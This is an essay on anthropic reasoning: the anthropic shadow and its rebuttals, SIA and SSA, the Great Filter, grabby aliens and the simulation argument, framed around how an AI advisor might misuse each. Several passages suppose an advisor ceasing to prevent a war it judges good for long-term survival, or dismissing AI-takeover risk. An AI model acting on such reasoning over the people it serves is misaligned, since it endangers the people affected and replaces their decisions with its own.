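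Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave the argument its name and standard form in *Anthropic Shadow*. The anthropic shadow is the set of possible past catastrophes that would have prevented our existence. They conclude that historical frequencies systematically understate the risk, because we can never find traces of such a catastrophe.

### The formula behind the claim

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. Let P be the chance that the catastrophe happens in some past interval, and Q the chance that humans survive it. We can exist today in two ways. Either the catastrophe never happened, which has probability 1 − P, or it happened and our ancestors survived, which has probability PQ. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is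 therefore:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This figure is lower than P when Q is below 1. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, it is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues divide P by 1/11, get 5.5, and say that the actual probability of such an event is 5.5 times our initial estimate. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they recommend "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

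They see a possible trace of the shadow in a plot of Earth's known impact craters, which shows no very large recent ones. If an object 100 kilometres wide had hit Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. They accept that evidence from beyond Earth reduces the bias. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know of the stars near the Sun, and that estimate does not depend on Earth's history.

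The idea spread well beyond risk analysis. The EA Forum's reference entry *Anthropic shadow*, last edited in 2022, presents the bias as established, and an AI system that relied on the entry would not learn about the objections.

### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have. It doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence.

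In his example, Earth has one inhabitant per generation. Before each generation there is an unknown chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. Jack, who lives after many generations, finds that eruptions happened with frequency f and that none was fatal. Jill lives on Mars, which has had just as many generations and faces no risk of extinction, and she knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history. A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack's existence, but Jill would still have existed and discovered it. If the shadow biases estimates, it should bias Jack's but not hers.

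But their evidence is almost identical. Both know how often eruptions happened, that none was fatal, and that Jack and Jill exist. They differ only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Whatever the value of P, their shared evidence leaves exactly two people that either of them could be, so learning which one they are gives neither of them evidence about P. If Jill should conclude that P is close to f, so should Jack.

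Thomas supports the claim about Jill with an analogy to coin tosses. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog has a known chance of barking whenever she sees heads, and she never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. Eruptions correspond to heads, and fatal eruptions to barks.

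The most disputable step in the argument is equating the two cases, because a fatal eruption, unlike barking, changes how many people exist. On some theories of self-location, someone who at first had no idea who or when they were could not treat the two cases alike. Thomas replies, as he did to the doomsday argument, that our ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on what someone in that strange position would think.

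He also explains the figure of 5.5. If the chance of an eruption is 1/2 per period and only one eruption in ten is survivable, survivors should expect to find eruptions in about 1/11 of past periods. That is correct. But an advisor has to answer the reverse question, which is what the chance is when the record shows 1/11, and for that question survival is itself evidence. Suppose Jack's record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption. Here is how it bears on a chance of 1/2 as against a chance of 1/11:

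| Evidence | Chance it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |
| One head in eleven tosses of a harmless coin | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow, which is a real effect. The first row more than cancels it, and the result is the same as for the harmless coin. Thomas calls looking only at the second row a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a negative medical test without considering how likely the disease was beforehand.

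The 2010 paper contains a more general formula that supports him. For N periods, each with a chance α of a disaster that is lethal with probability β, the probability that k disasters happen and observers survive is:

C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters in N periods. Survival enters only through the last factor, which doesn't contain α, so it can't change the estimate of how often disasters happen. With two disasters in four periods, and all values of α initially equally likely, the average estimate of α is 1/2, the observed frequency. Survival is evidence about how lethal disasters are, provided that some have happened. If k is zero, the last factor equals 1 and the record gives no information about β, as Ćirković and colleagues note.

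### One survived year

In a forum post with the same title as Thomas's paper, Rose (2024) put the chance of eventually agreeing entirely with the paper at more than 80 percent. In the comments, Trammell checked whether the result depends on the choice between the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA).

Suppose the annual risk of an extinction-level eruption is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. The world lasts at most two years, with one observer in each, and an eruption can happen only at the end of the first year. What should someone alive in the second year believe about the risk?

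Under SSA, if the risk is 1/2, a second year happens with probability 1/2, and a random observer in a two-year world is in the second year with probability 1/2, which gives 1/4. If the risk is 1/10, the same steps give 9/10 × 1/2 = 9/20. The probability of the higher risk is then

(1/4) / (1/4 + 9/20) = 5/14

or about 36 percent. Under SIA, the expected number of second-year observers, with the starting probabilities included, is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the higher risk and 1/2 × 9/10 = 9/20 for the lower one, so the answer is again 5/14. One survived year is modest evidence of safety under both rules. A full anthropic shadow would mean learning nothing and staying at 1/2.

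In Trammell's first version, which allowed a third year, SSA gives about 0.40 while SIA still gives 5/14. The difference comes from the doomsday argument, which applies because a person in the second year could have been in the third.

Lukas Finnveden objected that the exact match depends on there being only one planet. He took two planets, each with the same risk, and asked what a second-year observer on one of them should believe. If both planets survive, this person is one of four observers. If the other planet perished, they are one of only three and so make up a larger share of the total. That happens more often when the risk is high, so under SSA the higher risk loses a little less ground. The same calculation for a very large number of planets gives the last column:

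| Probability of the higher risk | One planet | Two planets | Very many planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.413 |
| SIA | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

Even with countless planets, the probability under SSA stays well below 1/2. Finnveden adds that the gap shrinks if the reference class includes many people whose existence doesn't depend on these catastrophes. Trammell replied that the remaining gap still comes from the doomsday argument, which raises the estimate of danger from the first year and weakens as time passes. After this exchange, Finnveden found Trammell's account compelling.

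The large shadow needs an unusual reference class. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) shows that it appears if there are very many inhabited planets and each person counts as a random pick only from people at the same point in their planet's history. Some planet will then have second-year observers whether the risk is high or low, so being one of them is no evidence about the risk, and the probability that it is high stays at 1/2. But it is hard to say what "the same point" means for real planets. It could be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first language. Neither Trammell nor Finnveden could find anyone who had argued for such a class.

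### Taking one's existence for granted

Crisford uses a game of Russian roulette to test the claim that existence is never evidence, since nobody can observe their own absence. A defender of the anthropic shadow could make this claim to avoid reference classes. The game has two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival is not evidence about which gun you hold, you should be indifferent between keeping it and switching for the next round. But your chance of surviving both rounds is about 50 percent if you keep the gun and about one in 1,000 if you switch, so anyone who would rather keep it is treating survival as evidence.

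In the forum discussion, Will Howard raised a cleverer version of the worry. He imagined drawing balls from a jar, where a red ball means death. Players who survive many rounds have seen only green balls, so they may choose another draw over an alternative with a known 10 percent risk. If 20 percent of the balls are red, that choice is wrong for every one of them, and Howard first concluded that survivors should keep their original estimate of the risk. He withdrew this after simulating the game. Only about one player in a hundred survives twenty rounds with a jar that is 20 percent red, while nearly all players with safe jars do, so most of the people who reach the choice are right to trust the record. His simulation agrees with the algebra, though it is not a proof.

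The wider dispute about existence as evidence continues. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) grants that only a world with life can contain observers, but argues that this doesn't explain why such a world exists. Brewer and colleagues also want people to use all their evidence while remembering that it could have been different. Both positions allow a record of survival to count as evidence.

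### Where survivorship bias is real

Thomas accepts that survivorship bias exists. In one of his examples, David looks for ten people who are a hundred years old and eat a Mediterranean diet, and notices that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because David chose them for being a hundred and could have found such people even if the diet were bad. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred, that would be good evidence for it.

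The same goes for Bostrom's fishing net, provided that someone grabbed it without thinking about the pond. But if its makers knew which fish were in the pond and designed the net to catch them all, its large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. So besides asking whether a sample could have come out differently, one has to ask how it came about and whether that process would have been as likely if the danger were greater.

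Earth would have been less likely to survive if it were dangerous, so its survival is evidence that it is safe. Trammell remarks that its survival is poor evidence about other planets, since we could only have evolved on a hospitable one. An advisor that used Earth's record to promise that a settlement elsewhere would be safe would be making David's mistake.

Ordinary safety records also carry this kind of danger. Suppose the health ministry asks how often high-security laboratories leak pathogens, and its advisor surveys the laboratories that are open today. If a serious leak tends to close a laboratory, the survey will miss the worst cases and the estimate will be too low. The advisor can correct this by adding the closed laboratories.

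### Bounds that hold even if the shadow exists

Two well-known estimates of extinction risk were designed to work even if our survival so far is no evidence of safety. The first arose from fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might destroy the Earth. The collisions might create a small black hole, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. They might also trigger vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Piet Hut and Martin Rees gave the usual reply, which was that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time and we are still here.

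Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that we would find ourselves on a surviving planet however often disasters destroyed planets. They looked for evidence that our existence did not depend on. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, since we would still detect the gravity of the remains. Many stars have survived even longer. This evidence covers all the disasters except vacuum decay, which nobody could observe before it reached them.

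For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, most regions of space would not last that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Using estimates of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in 1.1 billion years on average. The Brookhaven safety report suggested that nature triggers these disasters at least a thousand times as often as a collider would, which puts the annual risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion.

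In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, disputed both figures. A supernova or a strangelet can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so for most kinds of disaster Earth's late formation is no evidence of how often they happen. The argument still holds for vacuum decay, because a decayed region would never form planets. His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that on the safety report's own most cautious assumptions the natural rate is only ten times the collider's, which weakens the bound to one in ten billion. Kent also thought it highly contentious to call even one in a trillion "reassuringly small" when the stakes include everyone alive and all future generations.

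Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the collider had run for five years on a flawed safety report before Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument. If Thomas is right, the argument never had the flaw they repaired. He calculates that survival alone, taken at face value, implies at least 4.5 billion years between catastrophes at 95 percent confidence, compared with 2.5 billion by Tegmark and Bostrom's method. Their method discards good evidence, but the result is a cautious estimate, which is not a serious fault in a safety report.

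The second estimate covers all natural causes of human extinction together. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They compare this with the chance at a rate of one in 100 million per year, and rule out rates that make 200,000 years of survival too improbable by comparison.

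| Length of record | Record one-tenth as likely | Record one-millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 per year | 1 in 14,000 per year |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 per year | 1 in 140,000 per year |

They then ask how much the bounds would change if humans needed time to become able to study their own past. In one model, this ability comes from a single chance event that could happen at any time. Even if that event normally takes billions of years, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. When extinction is frequent, the few species that become observers do so unusually early, because those that would have developed later die out first. Observers in a dangerous world would therefore still have a short history behind them, whereas humans have a long one.

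The exception is a model in which the ability always takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years. Every observer then has a long history, so the record rules out much less. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible because hardly anything in biology or culture develops on such a fixed schedule. Thomas argues that they concede too much even here. Their calculation takes it as given that humans became observers, but surviving long enough to do so is itself evidence of a low rate. Including that evidence restores the original bounds exactly.

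They also remark that a machine would need to correct for selection if its ability to make an estimate were correlated with what it was estimating. So an AI advisor isn't exempt from the problem just because it isn't human, but it can also use Thomas's answer.

### False alarm and false comfort

Neither estimate covers risks that our ancestors did not face. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that they offer no similar guarantee about nuclear or biological warfare. The record for these risks is short, and an advisor can misuse it to overstate or understate the danger.

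Suppose for illustration that the annual risk of nuclear war is either 5 percent or 0.5 percent, and that the two are equally likely before we look at the record. Eighty years have passed without a nuclear war, which had a chance of less than 2 percent under the higher risk and about 67 percent under the lower. The probability of the higher risk therefore falls from 50 percent to about 2.4 percent, and the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is about 6 percent. An advisor that believed in a full anthropic shadow would ignore the eighty years and report about 23 percent. A government that was told 23 percent might well consider a first strike or an emergency evacuation that it would reject at 6 percent.

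Even if the anthropic shadow argument is sound, it would not justify that figure, because it applies only to events that leave no survivors. If humans have a 90 percent chance of surviving a nuclear war and the risk of one in the period considered is 1 percent, the 2010 formula raises the risk estimate by about 11 percent, far less than the nearly fourfold increase in this example.

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) takes the false alarm further. Turchin thinks that, even allowing for the anthropic shadow, Earth has at least millions of habitable years left. But he also infers "anthropic fragility", the idea that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue and that unexpectedly small human actions could trigger it. His main example is runaway global warming. An advisor that believed this could object to almost any large project, because a lack of past trouble would no longer count in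 the project's favour. If past survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, there is much less reason to think one is overdue.

A record of survival gives false comfort when people think it rules out more than it does. By the one-in-ten standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, eighty years without nuclear war rule out only annual risks above roughly 3 percent. If the annual risk were 1 percent, the chance of surviving those eighty years would still have been 45 percent, and nuclear war within the next century would be more likely than not. Five years without a catastrophe from powerful AI systems would rule out only annual risks above about 37 percent, assuming the risk stays constant while the systems change. The record for engineered pathogens has a similar weakness, since the tools improve every year. In all these cases the record is weak because it is short and the danger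 is changing, and an advisor should say so without appealing to observer selection effects.

### Forecasting a war from the need to survive

The 2010 paper is about the past, but in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, an essay on his blog and the forum LessWrong, Karlin (2025) stretches the anthropic shadow to cover the future. He assumes that artificial general intelligence is close and dangerous by default, and that each moment of experience is a random pick from all such moments in history. He argues that worlds that survive contain far more of these moments, partly because they remember or simulate their past, so we probably live in one. He reasons that if building advanced AI soon would usually be fatal, something must stop it, and he looks for a catastrophe before the early 2030s that sets AI back by years or decades without killing everyone.

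He considers two candidates most likely. One is an act of AI-linked bioterrorism that makes the technology taboo. The other is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would wreck the supply of advanced chips. He guesses that a conventional war would delay advanced AI by perhaps five years and a nuclear one by several decades.

The inference can raise a forecast a lot. Suppose ordinary evidence gives a 20 percent chance of such a setback, and that without one, humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving. If everyone survives the setback in this sense, the total chance of survival is 28 percent, and 20 of those 28 percentage points come from cases with the setback. Someone who takes survival as given will therefore put the probability of the setback at 71 percent, with no new information about Taiwan or terrorists.

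But nobody is entitled to assume future survival. Jack has a record showing that no past eruption was fatal, while Karlin has no such record for the 2030s. Random sampling doesn't supply one, and by itself it leads to the doomsday argument, so Karlin's conclusion depends on later beings producing enough memories or simulations of our time to reverse the effect. Turchin, who takes the shadow seriously, raised a different problem in a comment on the essay. He argued that a five-year delay would add far too few observers to matter, and that the war would have to hold civilisation at about its present level for roughly a thousand years. Another commenter, who posts as Ape in the coat, compared the theory to a belief in magic under a new name.

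Karlin admits that the sampling assumption may be false, and that waiting could be more dangerous than pressing ahead with AI. He still draws practical advice from the theory. He writes that people in Taipei and San Francisco might do well to plan their escape, and that a long stay in Latin America could look attractive. He recommends stoicism, since efforts to avert a prophecy tend to bring it about and warnings make no difference. No bunker would help against hostile superintelligence, but the theory suggests "that's the part we avoid".

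Someone who acted on this would be alarmed about the war and complacent about the AI, only because of an assumption about which moments of experience are typical. A government advisor who relied on it could do more damage. If the advisor told one side that war was 71 percent likely, that side might mobilise, and the other would respond. Karlin does not regard the catastrophes he predicts as good. But an AI advisor that cared only about humanity's long-term survival, and that accepted his argument, could come to see a war over Taiwan as the way humanity survives and stop trying to prevent it.

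## Reasoning that favours worlds with more observers

An AI advisor that adopts the self-indication assumption (SIA) no longer has to conclude from birth order that humanity will end early. But SIA gives extra weight to worlds with more observers, and this affects every other question whose answer changes how many people are in our position. For some of these questions in physics and astronomy, SIA can make an advisor almost certain of an answer before anyone has tested it.

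### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two remaining theories of the universe, T1 and T2, which fit the evidence equally well, and they are preparing an experiment to decide between them. As Carlsmith presents the case, a trillion times as many people are in our position if T2 is true as if T1 is true. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, because the odds are already settled:

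T2 : T1 = (1/2 × 10^12) : (1/2 × 1) = a trillion to one

Suppose the physicists run the experiment anyway. It gives the wrong answer only once in a million runs, and it favours T1. The odds on T2 fall from a trillion to one to a million to one, so the philosopher concludes that the apparatus failed. A second, independent experiment with the same result would make the odds even. The philosopher would agree with the physicists only after a third.

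One argument for the philosopher's odds is that if there were many universes, half T1 and half T2, almost everyone who bet on T2 would win. But everyone in a T1 universe who followed the rule would be wrong, and would still favour T2 after an experiment had convinced every physicist of T1.

Carlsmith grants that this is a bad result but argues that we should still be open to accepting it, mainly because the philosopher's reasoning is the same as the reasoning behind one-third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. He also gives an argument for one-third from Cian Dorr. In Dorr's version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, but if it landed heads, she hears a bell about an hour after waking on Tuesday. When she wakes, the four combinations of coin and day are equally probable. If no bell rings, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves three equal possibilities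 and a probability of one-third for heads. In the original problem she sleeps through heads-and-Tuesday instead of hearing a bell, and it is hard to see why that should change her answer. If tails instead led to a trillion awakenings, the same reasoning would give odds of a trillion to one for tails.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) does not reliably avoid this conclusion. As with the coin toss that creates one person or a hundred, SSA gives almost the same odds as SIA if the reference class also includes enough people who exist whichever theory is true. SSA also has an extreme implication of its own. With a reference class of 100 billion people, it multiplies the odds that I am the only person who ever existed by 100 billion, because I would then be certain to be me.

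Carlsmith compares the presumptuous philosopher problem to a dispute in population ethics. Adding up the value of every life is a simple and attractive way to judge populations, but it implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Some philosophers accept this "repugnant conclusion" because every way around it seems worse. Carlsmith thinks it may be right to accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion for the same reason, though he wants people to keep looking for a better theory.

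His argument is strong as a point about consistency, but the cases differ in a way that matters for an advisor. Beauty knows that the coin is fair and how many times she will wake for each result, because the researchers told her. In questions about the real universe, both the starting odds and the number of observers are guesses.

### The Great Filter

*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the philosopher's reasoning to the question of whether life spreads from star to star. It argues that we probably live in a universe where this happens, because such universes would have a billion times more civilisations. Our galaxy should then have many inhabited planets, which makes it harder to explain why we have seen nobody.

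Space near us looks dead, so any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically small chance of leading to a civilisation that expands and lasts. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this in nearly every case the Great Filter. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, describe it as at least one extremely improbable step in evolution. If that step is behind us, for example the origin of life, humanity has been very lucky and may have a long future. If it is ahead of us, we will probably fail as well.

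Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that SIA puts the filter ahead. Hanson explains her argument in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds of three planets each. They differ only in where the filter lies, and in each world it lets one planet in three through. Grace asks how many planets reach our stage, with intelligent life but no space settlement, and SIA weights each world by that number:

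| Position of the filter | Planets that reach our stage | Starting probability | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Before intelligence | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Before space settlement | 3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

The effect would be far more extreme with realistic numbers. If there are a billion suitable planets and the filter lets only one through, someone who initially thought a late filter was a million times less likely than an early one would end up thinking it was a thousand times more likely.

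The silent sky doesn't by itself imply that humanity is likely to die out. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins covers more than 200 orders of magnitude, so life may simply be extremely rare. SIA removes that explanation, because worlds where life is rare contain few people like us.

Hanson had relied on SIA to reject the doomsday argument. Grace's conclusion led him to drastically raise his estimate of the danger to humanity and become much keener on building refuges.

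*Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of her honours thesis, extends the claim to other rules. One is Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, in which a world's weight depends on the chance that anyone in it has exactly your experiences. If each of N people has a tiny chance ε of having them, the chance that at least one person does is about N × ε, so this rule favours populous worlds almost as much as SIA does.

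Under SSA the result depends on the reference class. If the class includes similar people who come after us and have survived most dangers, a late filter means fewer of them and so makes us more typical, which is the doomsday argument again. The abstract of Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, is more guarded than the summary and says that SSA gives different results with some parameters. The rule that Brewer and colleagues defend also removes the preference for populous universes, so the agreement doesn't extend to every rule.

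Even if Grace's argument is right, the filter may not be a catastrophe, because a civilisation that lives happily on one planet for a billion years looks the same from a distance as one that destroyed itself. The filter must also stop nearly every civilisation. If a billion civilisations reached our stage and nuclear war destroyed nine in ten, 100 million would be left to spread across space. An AI advisor that was told "the filter is ahead" and advised the health ministry to close the borders would be preparing for a danger far too mild to be the filter. Refuges may not help either, because if they worked, many other civilisations would presumably have built them and survived.

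The argument also assumes that many civilisations reached our stage early enough to have spread by now. If they all reach it at about the same time, the galaxy could be full of them with no filter ahead. That scenario has a low prior probability, but SIA favours it for the same reason it favours a late filter, so an advisor can't dismiss it on the prior alone.

### Using a silent sky to dismiss AI risk

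Grace also argued, in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, that SIA counts heavily against a scenario some people expect, in which a very powerful AI escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe to suit its goals. Any earlier civilisation that had done this in our part of the universe would have left visible traces, and we see none. If it is in our future, we would be the first, and the whole Great Filter would have to lie behind us. There would then be only one civilisation in our position, whereas SIA favours worlds with many.

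Suppose that ordinary evidence gives a 10 percent chance of such an AI, and that a million civilisations reach our stage if no such AI is coming. The odds against it are 9 to 1 before applying SIA and 9 million to 1 after. An advisor could present that figure to a government and recommend moving the whole AI safety budget to pandemics. A comment under Grace's summary of her thesis makes a milder recommendation, that we should worry less about AI relative to other threats to humanity's survival. The idea can appeal even without SIA, and *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* lists the absence of any AI catastrophe visible from Earth among its reasons for calm.

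One fault in the advisor's inference is that it covers only an AI that expands visibly. An AI could kill everyone and then break down, or people could use AI to make a weapon that ends civilisation, and the sky would look the same as it does now. Garrett (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is itself the filter and typically ends technical civilisations in less than 200 years, before they are established on several planets. SIA gives that hypothesis more weight. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives the standard reply, that an unfriendly AI should itself count as expanding, lasting life and we should be able to see it. Garrett's hypothesis therefore requires nearly every such AI to break down or never expand. That strong assumption makes the hypothesis doubtful, but not a million times less likely than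 an AI that expands.

SIA also lowers the probability of every future with expansion into space by the same factor. Grace notes that it makes peaceful settlement of space less likely too. The advisor can't use SIA to dismiss hostile AI while keeping a plan that depends on humanity settling space, because the relative probability of the two hasn't changed.

Lukas Finnveden (2019) points out in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* that the stakes change as well. If a million civilisations reach our stage and none goes further, each can influence only its own small region. If only one reaches our stage, it can influence everything they would have shared. The second case is a million times less likely under SIA, but about a million times more is at stake, so the two factors roughly cancel for someone who cares equally about all future life. Priorities should then follow the estimates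 from before any anthropic adjustment. Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* likewise suggests that early filters may remain among the most important cases to plan for, although SIA makes them less likely.

This reply doesn't help people who care mainly about those alive today. About eight billion lives are at stake whether or not anyone exists elsewhere, so the discount still applies for them. To resist it, they need to doubt SIA itself or point out that many AI disasters would be invisible from another star.

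### What humanity would gain by expanding

Finnveden's main question is how much of space other civilisations will fill. A simplified version of his calculation shows how SIA and the silent sky work together. Let x be the average number of expanding civilisations that should have had time to reach our galaxy by now. The chance that none did is e^(−x), so the silence rules out large values of x. If a fixed share of civilisations like ours go on to expand, then x is proportional to the number of civilisations like ours, and SIA multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by x:

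weight under SIA ∝ prior × x × e^(−x)

The factor x × e^(−x) is largest at x = 1. Suppose someone begins with probability spread evenly over every order of magnitude of x down to 10^−50. Given the silence alone, they would be 96 percent sure that x is below 0.01, meaning that nobody else is likely to be near. If they also applied SIA, they would be 1 percent sure.

Finnveden then simulated civilisations spreading at 80 percent of the speed of light. On average, Earth's probes were the first to reach only 5 percent of the space within their range. If Earth had sent none, other civilisations would eventually have filled 64 percent of that share. Under other assumptions about planet formation and probe speed, that figure ranged from roughly 50 to 80 percent.

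Under SSA, our existence is no evidence of how common life is, because a large enough universe will contain someone like us however rare life is. Most of the space within reach could well stay empty without us. Finnveden prefers anthropic decision theory, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but counts an act once for every copy of the agent who performs it. He argues that, for people who want to maximise the total good, it recommends the same acts as SIA. A comment on his post describes an exception. SIA favours a theory on which only Earth has life, but is certain to have it, over one on which every planet has a 50 percent chance of life, because we are twice as likely to exist under the first. Anthropic decision theory gives much more weight to the second, because it also counts similar reasoners elsewhere.

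These differences affect the value of preventing human extinction, if one judges by the distant future. If other civilisations would have filled 64 percent of the space humanity would settle, the gain depends on how good those civilisations would be. The table gives this gain per unit of space that humanity settles, where 1 is the value if all that space would otherwise stay empty.

| Value of an alien civilisation compared with ours | Space would stay empty | Others would fill 64% |
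|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 1 | 1 |
| Half as good | 1 | 0.68 |
| Equally good | 1 | 0.36 |
| As bad as ours is good | 1 | 1.64 |

Work that improves what humanity spreads, rather than only helping it survive, keeps its full value in every row. Finnveden puts AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in this group, because an AI with the wrong goals would probably settle space too. Someone who thinks alien civilisations are as good as ours would therefore move effort from preventing pandemics to making AI safe. Grace's argument seems to recommend the opposite, though both start from SIA and the lack of any sign of aliens. The recommendation depends on whether an advisor considers only how probable an AI disaster is or also what each kind of work can change.

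The "grabby aliens" model starts from a different surprise, that humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe. According to EA Forum's *Grabby aliens*, Hanson published the model in a 2021 paper with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. In the model, grabby civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, visibly change the space they control and stop new civilisations from arising there. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* says that the paper uses SSA implicitly.

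As an illustration, if civilisations could arise at a steady rate for a trillion years, only 1.4 percent of them would do so in the first 13.8 billion. If grabby civilisations fill all of space by year 30 billion, 46 percent of those that ever arise would do so that early. Under SSA, our date is then 33 times more likely if grabby aliens exist. The fact that we see no aliens is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the light from a civilisation expanding that fast reaches us only shortly before its probes do. A reply in the forum discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* concedes that the case under SSA weakens if planets around longer-lived stars support less life, since our early date would then be less unusual.

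So either rule can lead to the belief that rivals will take whatever space humanity leaves, and an advisor that held this belief might recommend settling space as fast as possible, whatever the risk. Finnveden's figures don't support any hurry. The expansion of the universe gradually puts galaxies out of reach, but a civilisation that started 10 billion years from now could still reach 15 percent of the volume that we can. A century's delay reduces that volume by about one part in 100 million on average. Rivals would add to the loss, but in a century the border between two expanding civilisations moves by less than a hundred light-years. A rushed programme that added even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would lose more on average than it gained by starting a century sooner.

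### When the number of observers outweighs any evidence

Carlsmith points out that SIA works just as well for absurd theories as for serious ones like T1 and T2. He compares the problem to a "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises a reward so huge that it outweighs any doubt about the promise. Suppose that countless hidden realms overlap with ours, each full of people having exactly your experience. You might give this idea a probability of one in 10^100, but if it implies 10^200 copies of you, SIA favours it by 10^100 to one. Nobody could test the idea, because the realms are hidden, and someone could always propose a rival theory with more copies.

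Taken to its end, this process leads to certainty that the universe is infinite, although cosmologists regard that as an open question. SIA then stops giving answers. In one of Carlsmith's examples, God tosses a coin and creates an infinite line of people. After heads, one person in every million has a red jacket and the rest have blue. After tails, everyone has red. You have a red jacket, which ought to favour tails, but there are infinitely many red jackets either way, so SIA cannot be used to compare the two outcomes. Counting red jackets per unit of space would help, but then the answer would change if the same people stood in different places. Carlsmith prefers SIA to SSA but is still "quite unsure" what to take from it about the real world.

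SIA has little effect where the number of observers can't vary much. If someone thinks the share of suitable planets with intelligent life is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 percent, their expected share is 50 percent, and SIA raises it only to 67 percent. SIA has no effect on many everyday questions, such as whether a vaccine works, because the answer doesn't affect how many people are in our position now. The danger is greatest for hypotheses about the universe, the origin of life, or copies of ourselves, where estimates of the number of observers can differ by a factor of a trillion.

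SIA's adjustment for the number of observers can make research look worthless. Suppose a government would gain $10 billion from knowing which of the two theories is true, and it asks an advisor whether to fund the physicists' experiment. An advisor that is certain of SIA gives T1 a probability of one in a trillion, so by its estimate the experiment is worth at most one cent. It would advise against funding the experiment, and it would have the same reason to ignore any physicist who disagreed.

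A little doubt about SIA changes this. Carlsmith notes that if the universe turned out to be finite, people would be tempted to reject SIA because its prediction had failed, which would mean treating SIA as a rule that evidence can count against. If the advisor is 99.9 percent confident in SIA and gives the remaining 0.1 percent to a rule that leaves the theories at even odds, T1 has a probability of 0.05 percent, and the experiment could be worth up to $5 million. If the experiment, with its one-in-a-million error rate, then favours T1, the advisor becomes 99.8 percent sure of T1 and loses most of its confidence in SIA.

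## The simulation argument and its effect on long-term plans

If advanced civilisations can create conscious minds in software, simulated people may vastly outnumber everyone else. Someone who can't tell whether he is simulated might then conclude that he probably is. An AI advisor that reached this conclusion could decide that most of the long-term future will never happen, that certain experiments might get our world switched off, or even that people should try to get it switched off.

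### Three possibilities and a formula

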